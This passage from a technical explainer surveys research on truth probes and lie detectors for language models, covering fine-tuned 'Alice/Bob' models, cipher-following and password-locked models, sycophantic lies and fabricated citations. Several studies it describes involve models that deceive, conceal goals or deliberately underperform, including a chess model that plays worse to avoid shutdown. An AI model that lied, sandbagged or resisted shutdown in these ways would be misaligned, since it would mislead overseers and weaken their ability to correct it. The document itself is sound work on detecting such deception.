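During fine-tuning, prompts containing the name "Alice" came with correct answers, and prompts containing "Bob" came with answers that followed the flawed rule. Given 42 + 35 = 77, the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob, because the flawed rule gives 87. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 models. They counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

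They then trained and tested probes under five conditions:

| Training cases | Test cases | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, all difficulties | Bob, all difficulties | The model's output becomes unreliable |
| Bob, with Bob's labels | Alice | The same change in reverse |
| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | The questions become harder |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | Both |
| All cases, without labels | Bob, hard | Nothing, since the probe has seen such cases |

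Training the probe on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones comes closest to real use. A team can check the model's answers to easy questions and keep the correct ones, but it can't tell when the model stops answering hard questions correctly.

### How much of the gap the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, with AUROC in place of accuracy:

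PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, measured against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. Both probes read the final layer, so they roughly represent what the model outputs for Bob and for Alice.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. It recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed and 75% when the questions also became harder. For the harder test, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so the probe's AUROC was

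0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.785, or about 0.79.

The probe therefore put about one pair in five in the wrong order, on questions where the model's output was little better than guessing.

Most of the shortfall came from the training cases. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels in Bob's contexts, it reached 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. A probe could therefore read the correct answers almost as well after "Bob" as after "Alice", but one trained only on Alice's easy questions missed some of them.

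Probes trained on Bob's labels also kept following Bob's rule when the prompt named Alice. The models seem to have represented both answers whichever name was in the prompt, and the labels determined which one the probe learned to detect. This helps a team with correct labels, but if the labels contain a systematic mistake, the probe could repeat it in every context.

Results varied widely between datasets. The AUROC column below converts each PGR of the best method back into an AUROC.

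| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR, best method | AUROC, best method | PGR, contrast-consistent search on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Sentence implication | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 | −0.04 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 | −0.04 |
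| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 | 0.85 | −6.25 |
| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | −2.76 | about 0.6 | −23.80 |

PGR is misleading when the floor and the ceiling are nearly equal. The capitals probe ranked 85% of pairs correctly, more than the average probe, yet its PGR is −1.03 because the formula divides a shortfall of 0.04 by a gap of 0.04. On the authors dataset, the gap rounds to zero, and PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. Fine-tuning had largely failed to teach the models Bob's mistakes on these two datasets, so there was little to recover. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall PGR, which kept such datasets from dominating the result.

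A weak probe can also have a high PGR. On modular addition, the PGR is 0.73 but the AUROC is only 0.57, because the models could barely do the task even for Alice.

Larger and more capable base models gave higher PGRs. In most of the experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the best method's PGR fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on the models they compared.

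### Training on everything, and detecting anomalies

Label-free methods did worse when they also trained on the hard cases, although being able to do so seems like an advantage. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when it trained on all cases, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose its sign. The principal-component method fell from 54% to 36%. One possible reason is that Bob's answers are as consistent across a contrast pair as the correct ones, so a search over both kinds of context can find Bob's answers instead.

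However, probes from these methods rarely switched to following the model's output, and a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes were better on average, but two that did equally well on the easy questions could differ greatly on the hard ones.

A team may not need the right answer if it can learn that the model's output is suspect. Mallen and colleagues built a detector for this from the probes they already had. For each question, they collected the scores of the probes at every layer into one list x. They calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ from Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual a new question was by

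distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector measures how far the scores are from their average, adjusted for their normal variation. For instance, the scores might indicate "true" in the middle layers and "false" in the late layers, which would be rare for Alice. The detector never saw an example of untruthful output, but it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

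Since every reference case contained "Alice", the detector might have been responding only to a different name. Its best version scored only 0.79 to 0.88 on capitals, authors and a set of science questions, where the models behaved similarly for both names, but almost perfectly on the rest. The name may explain part of the result, but the change in behaviour seems to matter too.

### Asking the model instead

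Mallen and colleagues compared probes with the model's output in the context where it errs. A team could also show the model its answer again in a new context and ask whether it is true. At Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this on stronger models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, which compares methods in five settings where Claude models make statements they internally represent as false. Three settings use models fine-tuned to do this. One of these models follows an instruction written in a simple cipher and denies that the instruction exists. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't check the denial, but the model demonstrably can read it. Another model solves mathematics problems well only if the prompt contains a password.

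The methods could use labelled data on unrelated subjects but no labels from the five settings. A probe trained on easy cases works under a similar restriction. Quoting the response back to the model and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honest answers before asking raised the average to 0.88.

The researchers dropped truth probes after poor early results, so there is no average probe score for the five settings. They had tried to repeat an earlier result, in which a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions detected Llama 3.3 70B's lies in role-play with an AUROC of 0.964. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same design reached 0.696, and reading only the last token raised the best score to 0.816. The probes also did badly on a model trained to pursue a goal and conceal it.

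Wang, Treutlein and colleagues caution that probes might do better with dedicated work. They also found one internal feature of Haiku 3.5 that marks correct multiple-choice answers, and it perfectly separated right from wrong answers in a setting where the model errs because the user seems to intend harm. A weighted sum could therefore extract the information in that setting, although a probe for truth in general had not been an effective way to find it.

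Anthropic's second study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a trained detector could do better than a simple question. The researchers used 12 settings that lead a model to contradict what it states under neutral questioning. In one, the prompt tells a chess-playing model that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high, and the model picks a worse move. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half.

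AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely above the score from prompting the same model without training it. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt alone. Detectors transferred between similar-looking settings, such as two kinds of pretended inability, but one trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

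Hopkins and colleagues tested fine-tuned and prompted detectors, not activation probes, and they induced models to lie by prompting them, without training them to do so. Their result is still a warning that a probe can score well on held-out examples of familiar errors by detecting the form of those errors. A team should therefore keep whole types of error out of the probe's training data and test the probe on them.

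Asking a model about its earlier answers may also work better in these tests than elsewhere. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained their models to give false answers in particular contexts, but not to defend those answers when someone quotes them back later. If a model gave the same false answer everywhere, because its raters shared a misconception or because it was consistently concealing something, asking again would produce the same falsehood. A probe could add the most with such a model, but few tests include one.

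### Whether the model still holds the right answer

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the user has a certain name. The model might represent the answer as false and give it anyway. It might have learned to map the name directly to the output. Or training might have taught it that the name changes which answer is right.

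The wording of Mallen and colleagues' prompts makes the last reading quite natural. In four of the 12 datasets, the question had the form "Does Bob think that this city is a capital?" If Bob always thinks the largest city is the capital, "yes" can be a correct report of his opinion.

These distinctions matter more for a lie detector than for a truth probe, because a lie detector depends on some internal sign that the model is contradicting what it represents as true, and a reflex may produce no such sign. A truth probe needs only the right answer to be present in the model, whatever produced the output. The 0.862 on Bob's hard questions shows that the right answer was present in those models.

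In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute examined seven families of existing purpose-built models and found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman while denying that it knew, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. The researchers therefore built 13 models and checked them more carefully. They discarded responses from the finished models if the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also set tasks that required the belief without asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The new models used the intended gender in 60% to 78% of such cases.

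Detectors that had worked on models merely prompted to lie did much worse on these trained ones:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts with honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores about 0.5. The AUROCs show that the probes still ranked many cases correctly, so some of the loss probably came from the cut-offs, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat.

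To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the subject, the researchers gave models that had not been fine-tuned the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on these models, so its drop on the fine-tuned ones probably came from the fine-tuning. The other probe was near chance even on the prompted models, so it had not transferred to this kind of lie at all.

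A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because researchers can prove that a model holds a belief it denies only if they can already detect the lie somewhere. The test therefore excludes the lies that are hardest to detect.

### How the training method changes the result

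Even if the model does hold the right answer, the way researchers trained it to give wrong ones can make the test unrealistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 purpose-built models and reports that comparing their activations on unrelated text with those of the original model was enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once and would leave much weaker traces. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

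Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied the training method while keeping the behaviour almost equally strong. They taught small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. Building the quirk into the model's original post-training data, instead of adding it afterwards, often made it harder to recover with interpretability tools. Passing the quirk from one model to another through sample answers usually made it harder still. Few trends held across quirks, tools and models.

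However, more realism doesn't always make a behaviour harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some released models had lost much of their general ability. Across 19 of the models with quirks, the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they favour, recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A crudely trained model can therefore make an interpretability method look better or worse than it is.

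None of these three studies tested truth probes, so the size of the effect on a probe is unknown. A team that wants its own test for the service records could still borrow their precautions. It could teach a model to assign everyone from a coastal town to the Navy whenever a certain cue appears, mix in ordinary chat data, and build several versions by different methods. Wang, Bau and Wallace also suggest blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

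new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

The team could lower q as far as possible while the model still gives the wrong answers, which keeps the rest of the model close to normal. If the probe recovers the true branch of service in only one version, its success probably depends on how that version learned the mistake.

Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers cannot reproduce every kind of mistake. It adds an error to a model that has already learned the facts, so the model can still represent the correct answer internally. A model that picked up the same error in pretraining may never have represented the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues also describe a model that never tracks the truth and instead relies on something that agrees with the truth wherever people can check. Such a model has no "Alice" contexts. A probe trained on labeled easy questions would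 learn to detect the substitute, and a good result on the Alice and Bob models would not reveal the problem.

### Models that nobody built for the test

Some deployed models give false answers because of how their developers trained them, without researchers planting the errors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3 models, for example, often state falsehoods when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have learned some of the facts.

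The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compared ways of telling truthful responses from untruthful ones. They trained the probe on unrelated statements, such as one about the blue whale, each preceded by an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3-32B | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model judges the response | 91.8% | 96.3% |
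| Censored model judges the quoted response | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same after honesty fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| Censored model answers a follow-up question about its own response | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

On the smaller model, the probe did as well as asking the model and wrongly flagged 3% of truthful responses, compared with 29% for asking. On the larger model, it wrongly flagged 43%, compared with 8% for asking. Casademunt and colleagues also used ten questions on the censored subjects to help choose the probe's layer and the wording of its instructions, which a team without answers to its hard questions could not do. The probe's main advantage was that it needs no further text from the model, whereas asking often requires a long written response.

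## How far probes transfer to harder questions and new subjects

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, hard questions had the same form as easy ones and differed only in details such as a smaller city or a larger number. Real hard questions may differ more from the training cases. They may need more reasoning steps or concern a different subject, and their wrong answers may be of a different kind, such as answers that please the user.

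A probe may score low on new questions because the answer can't be read from the model's activations, or only because the probe failed to transfer. Training another probe on the new questions with correct labels (an in-task probe) shows which explanation is right, as with the cases of intermediate difficulty.

### More reasoning steps

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi increased the number of steps while drawing on the same stock of facts about cities. They did the same for arithmetic:

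| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
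| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 13 |

At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts, but much worse on the five-city count. Training on the two-city count didn't solve the problem. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city count, where an in-task probe reached 0.82. Measured from 0.5, the level of guessing, it recovered

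(0.57 − 0.5) ÷ (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.22

of what the in-task probe could read. The answer was in the activations, and the probe trained on the easier task mostly missed it.

Probe performance seems to drop when the model has to count. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately without keeping a running total. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the in-task AUROC fell from nearly 1 to about 0.8, and a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. They caution that harder statements are also longer, but length alone would not explain why almost all of the drop comes with the third city.

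On the hardest arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three operations. With a prompt that asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59, so there was little signal for any probe to detect. That score is not a strict ceiling, because 700 training equations are few for 4,096 activations. The study covers only models of two to nine billion parameters, and a larger model may compute the answer where these did not. It also tests probes only on the last token.

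A team can often label questions with more steps by building them from single facts it has already checked. If it knows which branch of the military each of five men served in, it also knows whether "exactly two of these five men served in the Navy" is true. It should therefore train the probe on claims with as many steps as the hard ones, rather than on single facts alone.

### Probing after written reasoning

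A model that writes out its reasoning can split a long calculation into short ones, and a probe at the end of the text can then read the result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested this on models trained to reason at length. They split each reasoning text wherever the model began a new attempt, often marked by a word such as "wait". Another model extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The probe predicted whether the answer was right from the reasoning model's final-layer activations at the chunk's last token. The researchers allowed small neural networks as probes, but their search often chose a linear one.

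The table shows AUROCs for a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B. MATH contains harder problems than the school arithmetic in GSM8K, AIME comes from a difficult mathematics competition, and KnowLogic contains logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

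A probe trained on AIME itself reached 0.80 there. By the same calculation as before, the probe trained on school arithmetic recovered 63% of what was readable on AIME and the one trained on MATH recovered 87%, compared with 22% for the city counts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but written reasoning probably helps. The logic probe did better on AIME than on its own subject, so the AIME figures may be too noisy to rank the training sets.

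The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On AIME, the transferred probes' probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.25 to 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the in-task probe.

When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on a version of Llama without long-reasoning training, the probe performed much worse, so the signal depends on the model as well as the text. It also depends on the token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying activations from single tokens of written reasoning back into the model to test whether each was enough to produce the right answer. On average, activations from 17% of tokens were enough in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, the share ranged from 47% on simple true-or-false expressions to 4% on a task about geometric shapes.

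The reasoning text may already contain the information that the probe finds. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But a better text-based predictor did about as well as the probe across different questions, although the activations still carried some signal for comparing two answers to the same question. A team should therefore compare its probe with a language model that reads the reasoning.

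Known answers to easy problems can be used to label the intermediate steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) has the model continue many times from a given step, then labels that step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

### New subjects

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each dataset to tell right answers from wrong ones. Probes trained on any one of three collections of factual questions also worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject.

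The researchers then trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. Performance still fell well short of an in-task probe. Next they took the six separate probes, with weight vectors θ₁ to θ₆, and looked for the best combination

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

using correct labels from the seventh dataset to choose the α's. Even this combination did worse than a probe free to point in any direction. At least part of the signal for the seventh dataset therefore lay outside anything the other six probes had found. A more flexible design, with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism to choose among them, did no better than a plain linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

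The angles between probes are harder to interpret. Azizian and colleagues describe most pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal because the cosine of the angle between them was below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines for science questions, biology and TruthfulQA, with no pair above 0.31 in any of five models and most below 0.17. But two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 can reflect a real overlap. The plain cosine also predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59.

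Other experiments found much more transfer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventors. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes transferred to MMLU exam questions and to trivia. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because the short statements have cleaner labels.

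Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter trivia answers that the model had written. Of these answers, 55.3% were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right. It therefore rejected only about 7% of the right answers, but it also let through about 65% of the wrong ones. The filter removed some wrong answers, but passing it was far from enough to certify an answer as right.

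An earlier forum report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, tested about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets with Llama 2 13B. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best in-task probe, and the best probe kept about 93%. This measure overstates transfer because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the in-task probe is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score 56% on this measure.

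Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the probes had to detect. Bao and colleagues trained on true and false statements that the model had not written, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. When a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know a fact, its activations may show only that it is uncertain, not that its answer is false, and uncertainty may produce different activations in arithmetic than in biology. The experiments with supplied statements are the closer comparison for hard claims written by people, and the experiments with generated answers are closer for a model's report about its own safety.

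How well probes transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. This is a low bar, because guessing at random would score 0.5. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. The choice of layer may explain some of the failures, since Bao and colleagues read the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the activations still mixed truth with whether the sentence was negated.

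*How High Is 0.6?* gives a sharper example of the effect of model size. Published probes trained on "x is larger than y" were right about "x is smaller than y" 7% of the time on Llama 2 13B and 55% on the 70B version. A classifier given only the wording was always wrong. The larger model's probe no longer followed the wording, but its accuracy was still close to chance.

### Training on many datasets

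In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether narrow training caused the failures. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA. It was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where asking the model gave the right answer 63% of the time.

They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and left sentence completion, short factual questions and summarising out of training. A probe trained on the remaining datasets was right about 70% of the time on these three kinds of task, roughly 14 points better than a probe trained on a single dataset. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high accuracy, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. GPT models wrote the false answers in some datasets, and the probe may have learned to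 recognise the models' style.

This result is compatible with that of Azizian and colleagues, because broad training can improve on narrow training and still fall well short of training on labels from the target subject. They used six training datasets instead of about 40, and compared their probe with an in-task probe instead of a narrow one.

### New wording and fabricated citations

A subject may also be hard for a probe to read because the text is unfamiliar to the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, rearranging the words or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so every score was in-task. On short factual statements, the AUROC started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less like the model's usual input. On MMLU, the decline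 was about four times as steep. The decline was no less steep for questions the model could answer correctly than for the rest.

Negation was the exception, because the newly trained non-linear probes classified negated statements as well as the originals. The earlier failures on negation therefore came from the transfer. Translation clearly hurt the probes' performance, although the model predicted the translated text at least as well as the original. A team with hard cases in another language needs to test its probes on the same task in that language before trusting a low or high score.

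Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, which seems to conflict with the finding that probes transfer better in large models. Their probe on that model had more weights to fit, which may explain part of the decline. Their alterations are also artificial. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), moving medical questions between formal and everyday language left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a different source of questions caused failures. The same paper cites work in which probes trained on long texts transferred to short answers, but not the reverse. This is another reason to train on long texts if the hard set consists of long reports.

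The clearest recent failure of transfer comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026). Its general truth probe, trained on 4,026 statements made from TruthfulQA and school science questions, reached an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out statements. The probe failed to transfer to 4,587 citations that the probed model had written, about half of them fabricated.

| Probe | AUROC on citations |
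|---|---|
| General truth probe, chosen layer | 0.434 |
| General truth probe, best of 33 layers | 0.528 |
| General truth probe refitted to shuffled labels, 20 runs | 0.398 to 0.625 |
| Probe for how hard the question is | 0.522 |
| Probe trained on citations from other questions | 0.886 |

The general probe was no better than probes trained on meaningless labels. The last row shows that the activations did carry a readable signal, and the row above it makes question difficulty an unlikely explanation for the general probe's poor result. Naboulsi therefore interprets the result as a failure of transfer. He used a compressed copy of a model with eight billion parameters, so results may differ for larger models. The citation probe may also be detecting something narrower than truth, such as whether the model recognises the title. Either way, a team with no labels for citations would have had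 a probe that scored very well on ordinary statements but was useless for judging the citations.

### New kinds of falsehood

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested probes on five types of truth: truth by definition ("a triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inference, facts within fiction, and accepted ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for any one type worked well on the other four, even though a sentence about Frodo and a sentence about the boiling point of water are true for different reasons.

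The same probes largely failed to detect sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without context and then with a short biography of the user, who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model gave up its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a control in which the question and biography were the same but the model kept its answer. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55, while a probe trained on this task scored above 0.95.

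In a second test, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then broke the user's expectation, so the researchers counted them as lies. The probes again scored about 0.55. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels, so the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that models have some directions that encode truth in every domain, some that do so in several and some in only one.

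Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other lies. Probes trained on the first four types of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the assistant versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. A team with access to the pretrained model could run the same texts through it and fit a second probe to its activations, but 0.74 is still too low to rely on.

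### Many truths, or one that narrow training misses

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled. Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction can exist even if a probe trained on one domain fails to find it. A small model shows which experiments can distinguish the two views.

Suppose that every domain shares a truth feature of strength g and also has a separate one of its own, with strength s. For a claim with truth value t, either +1 or −1, the activations in the first domain are

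(g·t, s·t, 0, 0, …)

plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each activation. In the second domain, s·t moves to the next position, and so on. A difference-in-means probe trained equally on k domains has the weights (g, s/k, s/k, …), with one s/k for each domain. In a domain it has never seen, only the first weight detects truth, and the others add noise. Its score there is

AUROC = Φ(√2·g² ÷ √(g² + s²/k))

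where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With s = 3, the results are:

| Training domains k | Shared feature (g = 1): training domains | Shared feature (g = 1): new domain | No shared feature (g = 0): training domains | No shared feature (g = 0): new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

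When domains share a feature, a probe trained narrowly is perfect on its training domain and poor elsewhere. Broader training recovers much of the lost performance. But a single probe trained on nine domains scores 0.92 on all of them even when they share no feature, because it adds up nine separate directions. Good performance after joint training is therefore weak evidence of a general direction. A better test is whether the probe works in a domain that contributed no training labels.

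By this standard, the transfer among the five types of truth and the improvement Liu and colleagues found on new kinds of task are both strong evidence of something shared. The joint probe's success on sycophantic lies is much weaker evidence, because its training data included labelled sycophantic lies. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven datasets together worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, as one would expect if the directions were mostly separate. Ying and colleagues also accept that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones. In their experiments, pushing a model's activations along a general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while pushing along most of the domain-specific directions increased it.

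Most of the evidence fits a mixture of the two views. Plain statements of different types seem to share a direction, and the sharing seems to be wider in large models. Counting, fabricated citations and flattery depend much more on their own signals.

Ying and colleagues also offer a better measure of how similar two probes are. If w_A and w_B are the weights of probes for domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, the measure is

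cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B ÷ (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The plain cosine leaves out Σ, so it weights every activation equally, including those that hardly vary. For example, the probe weights w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a plain cosine of −0.92. If the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 0.995. The two probes give almost identical scores because the activation on which they disagree barely changes.

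Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probe A worked on domain B (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test cases. If probe B is nearly perfect in its own domain, a probe that agrees with it will almost always be right there too. Computing the weighted cosine requires labels from domain B, because the team needs them to obtain probe B.

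### Choosing the training domains

If a model represents truth along a different direction in each subject, a team should label cases as close to the hard set as possible, because examples from distant subjects add only noise. If the subjects share a direction, the team should label a few examples from each of many subjects, so that the probe's weights don't mostly reflect one subject.

The team can find out which advice applies by leaving out one domain at a time. For the service records, the domains could be claims about enlistment, promotions, medals, ships' crews and prisoners of war. For each left-out domain, the team trains one probe on the domain closest to it and another on all the remaining domains, then compares both with an in-task probe. If the broad probe usually wins, training on many domains is worth the extra work. If both fall far short of the in-task probe, neither is likely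 to be good enough for a hard set that differs as much from the training data.

The worst results matter as much as the average. When Azizian and colleagues applied probes to an unseen dataset at the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but 69% or more in a fifth of the tests. They then tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to set a cut-off that should keep the share of wrong answers accepted below a chosen limit, here 30%. The standard version averaged 25% but reached 47% or more in a fifth of the tests. A stricter version designed for several tasks averaged 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

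The training set should also include different kinds of falsehood. Sycophantic lies can be among the easy cases, since Ying and colleagues built theirs from exam questions with known answers. A team can do the same with well-documented soldiers, by having a user with an impressive biography insist on the wrong branch of service. A probe trained on these examples may still miss sycophantic lies about subjects that nobody can check.

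Joint training cannot help directly when the hard domain has no labels. The strong results for sycophantic lies, and the 0.886 for citations, came from probes trained on labelled examples of those cases. Without such labels, the probe gives no weight to the hard domain's own feature and can rely only on features that domain shares with the others.

The weighted cosine can still provide a warning. A team can calculate the covariance matrix Σ from activations on the hard set, without labels, and use it to compare two probes trained on different easy domains. If their scores on the hard cases are nearly uncorrelated, at most one can be accurate there. A high correlation is less informative, because both probes may be following the same wrong feature.

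## When the probe follows something other than the truth

Popular belief was the rival to truth in the two-feature example, but a probe can follow several other properties that match truth on the easy set. Each shows itself in a different way:

| What the probe follows | Why it matches truth on the easy set | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | People judge the easy cases correctly | A legend about a famous singer's time in the Marines scores high, although the records contradict it |
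| Agreement with a speaker | The people quoted in the training texts are usually right | The score rises when a user endorses a claim and falls when the user rejects it |
| Political slant | More of the true claims happen to come from one side | Of two equally accurate claims about military spending, the one from that side scores higher |
| Text style | The true claims come from reference works | The score falls when the team rewrites the same claim as a casual post |
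| Likelihood | Models learn from mostly accurate text, so they usually expect true statements | After several examples with wrong answers, wrong answers score higher than right ones |

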